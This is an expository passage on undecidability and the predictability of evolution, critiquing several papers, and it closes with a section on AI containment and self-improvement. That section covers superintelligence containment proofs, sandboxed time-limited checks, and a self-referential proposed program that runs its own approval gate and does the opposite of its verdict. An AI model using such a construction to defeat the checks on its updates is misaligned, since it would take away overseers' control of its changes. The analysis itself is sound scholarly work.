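Day's main example is whether a pandemic with the 1918 strain of influenza will ever happen again. He first considers a "closed" model with only a few strains and a finite number of people who can catch them. Because this model is finite, a forecaster can run it until it settles down or repeats and see whether the pandemic has occurred. An open-ended model has to allow for far more possibilities. The smallest of the virus's eight genome segments alone has about 800 letters and so about 4^800 possible versions, which Day puts at 10^400 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. When he treats the possibilities as infinite, a run may never settle down or repeat. He concludes that the question is unanswerable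 even with a perfect model, unless influenza evolution is progressive.

That conclusion is too strong, because a proof about the 1918 strain in particular could exist even if the general problem is undecidable. Day accepts this elsewhere in the article, saying that a theory could still settle every question about short-term change or, for example, the evolution of drug resistance. But his abstract for a talk on the theorem again describes certain evolutionary questions as "inherently unanswerable".

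Day says the theorem applies to deductive predictions, which follow from a model of how the process works, but not to inductive ones, which are similar to extending a trend line. Doctors make an inductive prediction when they expect viruses to become resistant to a new drug because they have seen it happen many times. He adds that drug pressure may push some quantity steadily in one direction, so that evolution is progressive on a local scale.

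The theorem also assumes a perfect model. Day mentions unknown starting conditions and unforeseen accidents, such as a volcanic eruption that changes air travel and so the spread of the virus, but sets them aside. The remaining difficulty is the usual one with reachability questions, which Day describes as working out where evolution will *not* go.

Iwasa showed in 1988 that a quantity called free fitness never falls in a broad class of evolutionary models. Day replies that many different populations can have the same free fitness, so evolution can continue indefinitely without changing it. The problem is that free fitness can stay constant. If it rose by at least one unit every generation, a population could never reach a state whose value it had already passed, even if many states shared that value.

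### Chance and finite size

In a random process, the present state determines only the probabilities of the next one. Day therefore replaces the single state at each generation with the set of states possible at that generation, which he assumes to be finite. The question becomes whether *x* is ever possible. If the process is open-ended, each generation makes at least one new state possible. If one generation added none, no later generation could either, and the process would be confined to a finite set. Evolution is progressive if the states can be renumbered so that the smallest number among the newly possible states rises every generation, and the proof then works almost unchanged.

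This version of the theorem is uninformative if mutation can turn any sequence into any other with some tiny probability, because every state is then possible and the answer is always "yes". Day responds that some genotypes are probably truly lethal, and that a better version would count only states whose probability exceeds a threshold. The published article uses such a threshold in its main text, but the appendix to the preprint proves the theorem only for states that are possible at all and describes the threshold version as a conjecture. Day's influenza question, whether there is a "significant probability" of another such pandemic, requires the conjectured threshold version.

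His other extension deals with the objection that real populations have only finitely many possible states, which makes every reachability question decidable. He considers a series of finite processes, each of which follows the same infinite process for some number of steps before it begins to repeat. He then tightens the definition of "decidable" to require that, for each *x*, the method finish within a number of steps that does not depend on the size of the finite process. A forecaster then cannot simply list every state, and the theorem holds again.

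The tighter rule constrains only the series as a whole, so for any one population of a fixed size, the allowed number of steps can be large enough to run through every state it will ever visit. The extension explains why an infinite model can be a reasonable idealisation of a huge finite one, but it makes no question about an actual influenza population undecidable.

### Adding a step counter

A more serious limit on the theorem is that it depends on what counts as a state. Adding a counter to the process that visits the halting programs makes its state a pair (*p*, *n*), where *p* is the *n*th program the search has found. We can decide whether (*p*, *n*) will ever occur by running the search until it has found *n* programs and checking whether the last one is *p*. This always finishes because infinitely many programs halt. Whether a state will occur is therefore decidable for every state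 and, by Day's theorem, the process is progressive.

Determining whether *p* will ever appear is no easier than before. The question now covers infinitely many states, (*p*, 1), (*p*, 2), (*p*, 3) and so on, and the answer is still "yes" exactly when program *p* halts.

The same thing happens with any simulated Turing machine M whose state includes a step counter that keeps running after M halts. Simulating a million steps settles whether M will be in a given configuration at step 1,000,000. To halt, M must reach some halted configuration at some step number, and no algorithm can determine for all machines whether this will ever happen.

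Real populations also have counters if the state includes enough of their surroundings. Suppose the state of one of Lenski's populations includes the label on its newest frozen sample, which changes every 500 generations. A state with the label 82,500 can then occur only between generations 82,500 and 83,000, so a forecaster with a perfect deterministic model could determine whether the population ever reaches that state by running the model to generation 83,000. Including the date in the state of an influenza population would limit the necessary run in the same way.

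Day considers a similar argument, that the second law of thermodynamics might give evolution a direction because the entropy of a closed physical system tends to rise. He replies that the entropy of the whole system need not be related to the population states that interest biologists. Similarly, including the freezer and the calendar makes the whole system progressive, but forecasters rarely want to know whether a population will have an exact genetic make-up on an exact date.

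### Strains and traits

Most biological questions are about sets of states. Day asks, for example, whether there will be another pandemic as severe as the one in 1918, whichever strain causes it. He argues that many genotypes can produce the same trait, so such a question is about whether evolution will visit "certain subsets of genotype space", and the limits in his theorem should still apply.

If every state had a trait of its own, this would be right, because questions about traits would include all the questions about single states. For traits that many states share, whether the process is progressive settles nothing in either direction:

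- A progressive process can have undecidable traits. In the search with a counter, let the trait be which program the search has just found.
- A process that is not progressive can have decidable traits. In the search without a counter, let the trait be the program's length. In a language that allows spaces at the end of a program, every length above some minimum has a program that halts, so a program of each such length will eventually appear.

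If only finitely many states have a trait, a forecaster who can decide whether the population will ever reach any given state can check them one at a time. If infinitely many states have it, the forecaster needs a further argument, such as one showing that a steadily rising quantity will eventually pass the highest value compatible with the trait.

Day says the limits might not apply if the number of possible traits is finite, but only if the traits alone are enough to predict the next generation. In the technical sense of "decidable" that his theorem uses, a finite number of traits is sufficient, because any finite set of yes/no questions is decidable, even if nobody knows the answers.

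The example of the 1918 strain has the same problem. Day represents the pandemic's return as a single state, numbered *x*. But no state recurs in open-ended evolution, so the exact population of 1918 cannot return. The strain could return, but in a population that differs in how many people the strain infects and which other strains are circulating. If genomes can have any length, there are infinitely many such populations. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a method exists for predicting the strain's return, regardless of whether evolution is progressive.

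### Later arguments about evolutionary prediction

Adler (2026), in *From episodes to populations*, argues for a similar limit without citing Day. He describes a model in which selection happens without reproduction. Patterns combine at random, and each new pattern has its own lifetime. Long-lived patterns accumulate, so they take part in more of the later combinations. In one example, AB lasts 10 generations, ABAB lasts 50, and every other compound of A and B breaks up at once. AB becomes common, which makes ABAB more likely to form, and ABAB then accumulates further.

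Adler concludes that when a population changes the conditions for its own next step, predicting its future cannot in general take less work than simulating its history. He allows for local prediction while the population changes slowly, but says that working out which patterns will dominate much later requires a full simulation. He bases this on Turing's result about halting, but leaves open whether such systems are Turing-complete.

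The argument is incomplete without Turing-completeness or a similar property. In the example with AB and ABAB, only those two patterns last, so a forecaster can rule out a takeover by any longer pattern without running a simulation. Growth rates in rock-paper-scissors also depend on the current population, but the product of the three shares is constant, which rules out many outcomes at once. When chance plays no part, Turing's result also does not apply to predicting which patterns will dominate at a given later time, because that is a step-*n* question. Adler's claim about the amount of work is a claim of computational irreducibility, so it would need the kind of proof that is still missing for Rule 30.

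Pence, in *Randomness, Chaos, and the Predictability of Evolution*, is pessimistic for reasons that Day's assumptions exclude. Biologists can rarely observe enough organisms in enough environments to estimate fitness well, though Lenski's bacteria are an exception because the laboratory can thaw and re-run them by the billion. Pence also relies on simulations by Michael Doebeli and Iaroslav Ispolatov, in which the advantage of a trait depends on how crowded the population is. The probability of chaos approached 1 as the number of traits rose to about 75, even when the external environment never changed. As Pence notes, time in that model does not correspond to years or generations, so it is unclear how soon the chaos would matter in nature. Knowing the exact starting state would remove the obstacle of chaos, but it would not make any state of Day's non-progressive processes easier to rule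 out.

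## Whether growing complexity requires undecidability

Evolution seems to produce ever more complex organisms. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil argue that if a system's complexity keeps growing without large setbacks, no algorithm can list the times at which the system is adapted to its environment. They present this as a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. But their results imply that no system following a computable rule in a computable environment can meet their conditions.

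### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record is likely to produce it. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages.

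Most strings are close to incompressible. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 programs shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of those strings has a complexity below 10 bits.

No algorithm computes the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every string. If one did, a program a few thousand bits long could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That string's complexity would then be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints a string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but confirming that no shorter program prints it would require knowing which of the shorter programs never halt.

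The conditional complexity K(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* from the input *y*. If *y* contains a copy of *x*, K(*x*|*y*) is very small.

### How complexity grows with time

In a deterministic system with a computable rule, a program can produce the state at step *t* if it contains the rule, the starting state and the number *t*. Therefore

K(state at *t*) ≤ K(rule) + K(starting state) + K(*t*) + a constant.

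In the bound on a state's complexity, only K(*t*), the complexity of the step number, changes as the system runs. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, and a simple code uses 11 more bits to mark where the number ends. Row 1,000,000 of Rule 30 has 2,000,001 cells and looks random, but its complexity is at most about 31 bits more than that of the rule and the single black cell it started from.

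If the system never repeats a state, the state also determines the time. A program can run the system until a given state appears and count the steps, so K(*t*) is at most K(state at *t*) plus a constant. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the state and the complexity of the elapsed time never differ by more than a constant.

This growth is slow, because doubling the running time adds only about one bit. It is also uneven. The state at step 2^1000 is simpler than most of the states before it, because the number 2^1000 has a very short description.

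The same limit applies to simulated evolution. After a million steps, the complete state of an Avida run can be at most about 31 bits more complex than the program, its settings and its random seed combined, however varied the organisms look.

K is also a poor test of open-endedness. Only finitely many objects have a complexity below any given limit, so every system that never repeats eventually exceeds every limit. A machine that prints all strings in order passes this test, so Hernández-Orozco and colleagues look for a stricter one.

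### Adaptation as a short program

They call a system in state M ε-adapted to an environment E if the conditional complexity K(E|M) is at most ε, which means that some program of at most ε bits can compute E from M. In their simplest example, E is the position of food on a grid, and an organism is adapted if a short program can read that position from its genome. In a richer version, E is a function that gives the position of the food for any grid the organism might see.

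An organism can be adapted once by accident, so the paper also defines two lasting forms of adaptation. A system *converges* to a fixed environment if it is adapted at every step after some point. A system *converges weakly* to an environment that changes according to a computable rule if it is adapted at infinitely many steps.

Under this definition, an organism counts as adapted if a short program could extract the environment from its state, whether or not the organism does so itself. An organism with the food's position written in DNA that it never reads would count as adapted even if it starved.

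### Adaptation times that are simple but unpredictable

Suppose an algorithm D can determine, for any step, whether the system is adapted. We can then describe the first adaptation time as the first step for which D outputs yes, so its complexity is at most the combined complexity of D, the rule, the starting state and the environment, plus a constant. If the first adaptation time is much more complex than the system and its environment, no short algorithm can find it.

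A time can have low complexity and still be very far in the future. The record run of a six-state Turing machine is too long for any computer to follow step by step, but a description of the machine is enough to specify the run's length.

A simple adaptation time can also be impossible to predict, because predicting it can require solving the halting problem. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe a system that simulates a Turing machine while unadapted and switches to a copy of E when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will ever adapt. They also claim that the adaptation times of such systems can be more complex than the systems themselves by any computable margin. This is false for their example, because the system and the short instruction "run until it switches" together describe the adaptation time. Earlier in the same article, they prove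 that a machine's halting time is never much more complex than the machine.

### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity (K) is highest for coin flips, which have no structure, so Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use three other measures, all of which give low values to both very regular and random objects.

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel proposed, splits a description of an object into a program, which represents its structure, and data, which represent the noise. The program has to halt on every input, and the two parts together may be only a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest description. The sophistication is the length of the shortest program that fits these conditions. For example:

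- For a million coin flips, the program is "print the input" and the data are the flips, so the sophistication is close to zero.
- For a million zeros, a short program does everything without data, so the sophistication is again low.
- If someone writes every coin flip down twice, the program is "write each input bit twice", and the data are the original flips. There is a little more structure, but not much.

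A highly sophisticated object needs a long program that cannot be shortened by moving some of its content into the data. Such an object never has a short description, because a short program that prints it could serve as the structure, with no data. Coarse sophistication is a variant that does not depend on how much longer than K a description may be. It is the smallest value, over all descriptions of the object, of twice the program's length plus the data's length minus K.

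Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how long an object takes to produce from a description that is close to the shortest. A string of zeros and a string of coin flips are both shallow, because programs close to the shortest print them quickly. The busy beaver version expresses a running time in bits, as the length of the shortest halting program that runs at least that long. For each program that produces an object, the total is its running time in these bits plus the number of bits by which it is longer than K, the length of the shortest such program. The object's depth is the smallest of these totals.

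### The theorem about growing complexity

Strong open-ended evolution, in the paper's sense, requires that every state eventually be followed by a more complex one. It also requires that any drops in complexity stay small compared with the complexity itself, so that complexity minus the permitted drop grows without limit over any infinite selection of states. The machine that prints all strings in order fails the second requirement because it keeps producing regular or random strings.

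The theorem says that if a weakly converging system has strong open-ended evolution, by any of the three measures, no algorithm can compute its list of adaptation times. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with sophistication:

1. Suppose that some algorithm can compute the list of adaptation times. Then one fixed program turns any index *i* into the *i*th adapted state.
2. Most indices are almost incompressible. A description of the *i*th adapted state cannot be much shorter than such an index, because a program can recover *i* from the state by running the system until the state appears and looking up its place in the list.
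3. The fixed program together with *i* is therefore close to the shortest description of the state. The fixed program represents the structure, and *i* represents the noise.
4. The fixed program never gets longer, so infinitely many adapted states have low sophistication, and the system does not have strong open-ended evolution.

In a row of Rule 30 with an arbitrary number, the structure is "Rule 30 from a single black cell" and the row number is noise. The rows widen forever, but those with arbitrary numbers do not become more sophisticated.

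The bound that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove also contains a term that grows like log log *i*, which is about 5 bits for the billionth state. They rule out steady growth at this rate by considering only the states with indices 2^(2^*i*). Complexity would rise in proportion to *i* along this shorter list, but the bound also applies to the list and does not allow such growth.

By the theorem, no algorithm can list all the steps at which the state is adapted, although anyone can find the state at step *n* by running the system. A corollary is that no algorithm can list even an infinite subset of these steps.

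### Why no computable system qualifies

The states can be computable even when the adaptation times are not, because adaptation depends on whether a suitable program exists, and some candidate programs may run forever without producing output. But a forecaster can confirm every case of adaptation by finding the program, running it on the state and comparing its output with the environment.

A search in rounds, like the one that records halting programs, can therefore list all the adaptation times. In round *r*, it runs every program of at most ε bits for *r* steps on each of the first *r* states, and records a state's time whenever a program outputs the environment for that state.

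By the corollary, this is impossible for a system with strong open-ended evolution, so no computable system in a computable environment can both be adapted infinitely often and have strong open-ended evolution in its adapted states. The same limit holds when all states are considered instead of only the adapted ones, because the list of all steps (1, 2, 3 and so on) is computable and the proof above applies to it directly.

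The theorem is therefore true, but no system in the class it covers meets its conditions. The argument shows that no computable rule can make complexity, by these measures, grow forever without large setbacks. It does not show that an open-ended computable system must have an undecidable future, because no computable system is open-ended in this sense.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also conclude that the behaviour of adapted organisms keeps changing in unpredictable ways. They identify the behaviour with the program that extracts the environment from the state. There are only about two million programs of at most 20 bits, so if ε is 20, the behaviours must eventually repeat, and only their order could be unpredictable.

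Other researchers have accepted the result without this restriction. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* cites it as a formal proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. In *Emergence in artificial life*, Gershenson (2022) accepts the result for open-ended evolution but denies that undecidability is necessary for emergence, which he defines as information present at one scale and absent at another.

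A review of *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* on Amahury López-Díaz's website raises the biological objection that adaptation is not the same as growing complexity, since organisms may become simpler, specialise or stay the same for long periods. Tierra's parasites are an example.

### Chaitin's model of evolution

The article's only example of strong open-ended evolution comes from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Each organism is a program whose task is to approximate Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The first *n* binary digits of Ω are enough to settle the halting problem for every program of up to *n* bits. A mutation is a randomly chosen program that takes the current organism and outputs a new one, which replaces the old one if it gives a better approximation. Chaitin proved that this search is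 far faster than trying every possibility and takes about the square of the time needed when mutations are chosen intelligently.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use a deterministic version, in which the next organism is the program that runs longest before halting among all programs within *w* mutations of the current one. The distance *w* starts at 1, increases by 1 whenever the search finds no improvement, and returns to 1 when it finds one. The successive records are values of the busy beaver function, and the *i*th value has busy beaver depth *i*, so the complexity rises one bit at a time and never falls.

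No computer can run this model, because choosing the program that runs longest before halting requires knowing which programs halt. Even the state at step *n* is uncomputable. The authors acknowledge that the system "might also seem unnatural", but compare it to the biosphere, which they describe as a huge parallel computer that approximates solutions to the problem of survival. They liken extinction to halting, because we can observe it once it has happened but may not know beforehand whether it will.

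The analogy explains why some questions about survival could be undecidable, but it does not show that a biosphere can do what the model does. A biosphere that follows a computable rule can approximate the busy beaver values only as well as a computer can, and it is subject to the limit on computable systems.

### What random mutation adds

The theorem covers only deterministic systems, but real mutations may be random. Describing one random change to a single letter of the *E. coli* genome takes about 24 bits: 22 for the position among 4.6 million letters, and nearly 2 for which of the other three letters replaces the old one. Writing down the number 50,000 takes only 16 bits. A single mutation can therefore add more to a genome's complexity than 50,000 generations do in a deterministic system with one step per generation. A hundred independent mutations would add roughly 1,800 bits, after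 accounting for their order not mattering.

Randomness removes the limit on K but does not by itself produce strong open-ended evolution, because random letters are noise and add almost nothing to sophistication or depth. Selection might turn enough of this noise into structure, but the theorem does not show whether it can. Biologists cannot find out by measuring genomes either, because no algorithm computes K, sophistication or depth in general.

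### Whether the result holds for other measures

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that computability sets a similar limit for every "adequate" measure of complexity, but they do not define "adequate". They acknowledge that an algorithm Bennett described, which produces objects of great logical depth, poses a difficulty.

In a simplified version of his idea, we choose a time limit *T*(*n*) for each length *n*, such as 2^(2^*n*) steps. We run every program shorter than *n* bits for that long, then print the first string of *n* bits that none of them has produced. Such a string always exists because there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits and only 2^*n* − 1 shorter programs.

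The string has a short description, since *n* and this recipe are enough to produce it. If *n* is large, every program nearly as short as the shortest one has far fewer than *n* bits. These programs all take more than *T*(*n*) steps, because otherwise the search would have found the string. So a system that prints these strings for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on follows a computable rule and produces objects whose logical depth is above a limit that rises forever.

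The paper's reply is that the algorithm's guarantee depends on how far a description may exceed the shortest one, and that the growth may not be stable for time limits that are themselves complex. Fixing *T*(*n*) by a formula avoids complex time limits, but the depth of some strings may be far above *T*(*n*). Depth could then still fall a long way from one string to the next, which strong open-ended evolution does not allow. This leaves open whether a computable system can satisfy both requirements for logical depth, and the conjecture depends on what "adequate" means.

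### Finite systems with changing rules

Some researchers define open-endedness in a way that can be checked on finite systems. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, start from the fact that a ring of *w* black and white cells under a fixed rule must repeat within 2^*w* steps. They divide a system into two interacting parts, an "organism" and an "environment", and call the organism open-ended if it passes two tests:

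- *Unbounded evolution*: the sequence of its states, or of its rules, does not repeat within 2^*w* steps.
- *Innovation*: no single fixed rule of the same type, acting on an isolated ring of the same width, produces the same sequence of states.

The experiments compared three ways of changing the update rule on rings of 3 to 7 cells. The rule can change at every step but is always one of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Each of these lists eight outputs, one for every combination of states of a cell and its two neighbours.

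In the state-dependent design, the organism's own state affects its rule. At each step, the program counts how often each combination of three neighbouring cells occurs in the organism and in the environment, which is another ring with a fixed rule. If a combination is present in the organism and at least as frequent there as in the environment, the program flips the rule's output for that combination. In one example, an organism with Rule 30 contains the combination 101 more often than its environment does. Flipping the output for 101 adds 32 to the rule's number, so the next step uses Rule 62.

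In the environment-driven design, the environment is a ring of eight cells whose state, read as a binary number, gives the number of the organism's next rule. In the random design, each of the rule's eight outputs flips with 50% probability at every step. All the random runs eventually reached a row of a single colour. Such a row can never develop a pattern again, because every cell has the same neighbours and so gets the same new colour.

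The table shows the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

| Width | Steps to exceed | State-dependent, equally wide environment | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
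| 7 | 128 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.0005 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that state-dependent rules, which they regard as typical of life, work better than the alternatives. They base this on how the percentage of open-ended runs changes with size. The environment-driven design has the highest percentage at widths 3, 4 and 5, but it falls steeply and produced no open-ended runs at width 8 or above. Its eight-cell environment usually repeats after far fewer than 256 steps, and the organism's rules then repeat too. The state-dependent design's percentage falls less, particularly with a wider environment, but five small widths are weak evidence about what happens in large systems.

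The comparison with fixed rules is less informative, because Adams and colleagues defined their two tests so that only systems with changing rules could pass. A stretch of cells inside a larger Rule 30 row may go a long time without repeating, but they regard this as trivial because the novelty comes from outside the stretch.

Open-endedness in this sense does not require undecidability. An organism with seven cells counts as "unbounded" if it goes more than 128 steps without repeating. But the organism, its rule and its environment together form a deterministic system whose own rule is fixed. If the environment also has seven cells, the state of the whole system is 22 bits (7 for the organism, 8 for its rule and 7 for the environment), so it must repeat within 4,194,304 steps. A laptop can run it that far, which is enough to settle every reachability question about it.

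### Recurring patterns in random networks

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* defines a measure called Ω, unrelated to Chaitin's Ω, that applies to larger finite systems. It measures how much time a system spends in long recurring patterns. A Boolean network is a set of nodes that are each on or off, and each node has a table that determines its next value from the values of some other nodes. Biologists use these networks as simple models of genes that regulate one another, in which the recurring patterns represent cell types.

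The program tracks a run for *T* steps. A recurrent episode begins when the network returns to a state it has visited before and ends when it enters a state it has never visited. The episode's cycle length is the number of steps between the earlier visit and the return that began the episode. The program multiplies each episode's cycle length by its duration, adds up the products, and divides the sum by *T*².

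If a network settles into a cycle of 10 states and stays there for almost all of a million steps, Ω is about 10 × 10^6 / 10^12, or 0.00001. If it instead spends 500,000 steps in each of two cycles of 100,000 states, Ω is about 0.1. Ω is also near zero for a process that jumps to a new state at every step, because none of its patterns last.

López-Díaz and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks of 100 nodes for each of a series of average connectivities, from 1.1 to 4.5 inputs per node, and ran each for a million steps. They then modified the networks in five ways, all of which add chance:

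- switching now and then between complete sets of tables;
- flipping single table outputs at random;
- allowing contradictory table entries, which the majority of the inputs resolve;
- making some outputs depend on whether any, or all, of a further group of nodes are on;
- choosing some outputs by a coin flip and making some pairs of nodes copy each other.

When all the nodes updated together and had similar numbers of inputs, switching between sets of tables gave the highest Ω at low and medium connectivity, and the "any or all" conditions gave the highest at high connectivity. When the numbers of inputs varied widely and a random group of nodes updated at each step, switching between tables gave an Ω close to zero, but the "any or all" conditions still did best at high connectivity. The unmodified networks had values near zero throughout, and random flipping also did poorly. The researchers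 show each method only at the settings that gave its best overall result.

They describe the successful methods as "undecidability-adjacent" and suggest that such mechanisms enable lasting novelty. The experiments do not test this, because a network of 100 nodes has finitely many states and the modifications make its behaviour random, not undecidable. Their check on cellular automata also counts against a link. Rule 90, which a simple shortcut can predict, had a higher Ω than Rule 110, which is Turing-complete on an infinite row. They explain that Rule 90 on a ring can produce long cycles that repeat exactly, while Rule 110 rarely returned to an earlier row within the time they allowed.

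López-Díaz and colleagues state that Ω works as a measure only for a limited time. A cycle in a network of *N* nodes has at most 2^*N* states, and the episodes together last at most *T* steps, so Ω is at most 2^*N* / *T*. For a network of 10 nodes and a million steps, this bound is about 0.001, and for any fixed network it goes to zero as the run gets longer. They fix the list of nodes in advance, so Ω cannot capture the appearance of a new gene or a new level of organisation. It also does not show whether a recurring pattern is useful to the organism.

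### Evolution as an escape from undecidability

In *Biological arrow of time*, Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024) interpret the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of the genetic code and of multicellular life, as repeated escapes from undecidability. In their account, organisms come to store a compressed description of themselves, as a genome does, but any such code leaves some possible forms without a description. A transition fills this gap by introducing a richer code, which then has gaps of its own. They compare this to a Turing machine that can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers the halting problem for ordinary machines. The extended machine can solve problems that ordinary machines cannot, but it has its own halting problem that it cannot solve, so the process can go on forever. Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture and an interpretation,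 and say that organisms do not need to contain actual oracles. The comparison also leaves out a simpler explanation, which is that a genome of limited length has only finitely many possible versions and so runs out of descriptions whether or not anything about the organism is undecidable.

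## Arguments that self-improving AI cannot be predicted or verified

Several authors have applied these limits to software that rewrites its own code. Some argue that nobody can predict what such software will do, and others that nobody can verify that it will stay safe. These are different claims. For example, nobody knows a shortcut for predicting Rule 30, but a short proof shows that its pattern never dies out.

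### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Their containment system needs an algorithm that takes a program and its input and determines whether the run would harm people. The system then blocks the run if the answer is "yes" and allows it if the answer is "no". The argument has three premises:

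1. Containing a machine requires an algorithm that always gives the right answer to this question.
2. No algorithm does so for all programs and inputs.
3. A superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and its programming language contains an operation that harms people.

The proof of premise 2 is a reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a program that runs it and then carries out the harmful operation. The Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so the program does harm if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem.

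Premise 3 is too weak for the conclusion. A program could simulate any Turing machine it is given, throw away the result and print "done". Even if its language contains a harmful operation, the program never uses it, so it is harmless on every input. The conclusion requires a machine whose harmful acts can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation. If a coding assistant has full access to the internet and runs whatever code its users paste in, no algorithm can determine for every piece of code whether running it will do harm. This is the strongest form of the argument, but it applies only if developers give the assistant those permissions.

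Premise 1 is stricter than safety requires, because it rules out blocking a harmless program. Suppose the containment system runs each program in an isolated simulation for up to a million steps. It allows the real run if the program finishes within that limit without causing harm, and blocks everything else. If the simulation is accurate, this system never allows a harmful run and always reaches a decision, but it also blocks every harmless program that needs more than a million steps.

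In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, worries that observers might not know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped, which he concludes would make it "unusable". A time limit removes this problem, because the system can treat a missing answer as a reason to block. A harder problem, caused by missing information rather than undecidability, is that the input to a superintelligence may include the state of the whole world, which nobody can copy into a simulation.

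The journal version of the paper adds that approximate methods may work, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. The time-limited simulation also makes errors, but only by blocking harmless programs.

### From every program to one program

The headline of the Max Planck Society's article says that we could not control superintelligent machines, but the text says only that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would cause harm. The headline follows from this only if the lack of a general method means that no particular machine can be shown to be safe.

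*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), rejects that step. Engineers study particular programs, and a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. In reply to premise 3, CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle.

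This reply is logically valid, but it does not show that any given AI system will be one of the provable cases. CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The Antihydra is a possible counterexample, because nobody designed that six-state machine to be difficult, though nobody knows whether it is unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that checking a superintelligence must be harder than checking a Turing machine with a few states, and note that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved when they wrote. The proof of the fifth busy beaver value has since settled all of them. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a thousand-state machine that only ever moves right is easier to analyse than the Antihydra.

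They also conclude from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can recognise whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that intelligence depends partly on speed, which is not a behavioural property. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, even if its answers were excellent. He concludes that the question remains open.

A different reduction goes some way towards repairing the argument. Take an intelligent program N and any Turing machine M, and write a program that does the following with an input of length *n*:

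1. Run M for *n* steps.
2. If M has halted by then, loop forever. Otherwise, do what N would do.

If M never halts, this program gives the same answers as N and is almost as fast. If M halts, the program freezes on every input above a certain length. An algorithm that recognised intelligence could therefore solve the halting problem, provided that a program that freezes on all long inputs does not count as intelligent. That condition is reasonable if the program freezes on anything longer than a page of text, but less so if it freezes only on inputs longer than anyone will ever type.

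### Irreducibility and the decision to release

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence would apply to AI systems as much as to cellular automata. It supports a different argument, about prediction:

1. Almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations.
2. The behaviour of a capable AI system is not obviously simple.
3. If a forecaster's computations are no more sophisticated than the system's, the forecaster cannot find the outcome with substantially less work than running the system.

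Premise 1 is a conjecture, and premise 3, like the argument about Rule 110, does not account for differences in speed. Even if all three premises were true, developers who knew the system's future input could run a copy on a faster computer to see what it would do. An assistant's input depends on what its users will type next week, so the main difficulty is again missing information. The argument also would not rule out verification, as Rule 30 shows.

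The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes from doubts about verification that "an AI should never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances." Alfonseca and colleagues quote him when they consider a superintelligence that experts test in perfect confinement before deciding whether to release it. His conclusion follows only if anything less than complete verification is worthless. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs are not among the troublesome cases. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because systems that learn can change their behaviour.

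### Automatic approval of updates

AI systems already take part in their own development. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which an agent proposes a change to its own code, prompts or model, and an automated gate, such as a set of tests or another model, accepts or rejects it. In *The AI Scientist*, for example, a language model generates research ideas, writes code and runs experiments, and a second model or a scripted checklist reviews the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests as its gate.

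Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof assumes that:

1. The gate always reaches a decision.
2. Whether an update is an improvement depends on what the new program would eventually do, with no time limit.
3. A proposed program can run the gate on itself.

Suppose the current program outputs 0 on some task and a better program would output 1. The proposed program runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate approves and 1 if the gate rejects. If the gate approves, it has accepted a program that is no better than the old one, and if it rejects, it has turned down an improvement. This is the program D from the halting proof, with "approves" in place of "halts".

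Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways around the result:

- A gate might only have to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. A list can then consist of copies of the current program and one program that becomes better only if the gate does not choose it.
- A gate might use random numbers and be right at least two thirds of the time. Another program could go through all the possible random numbers and take the majority answer, which would give a perfect gate without randomness.
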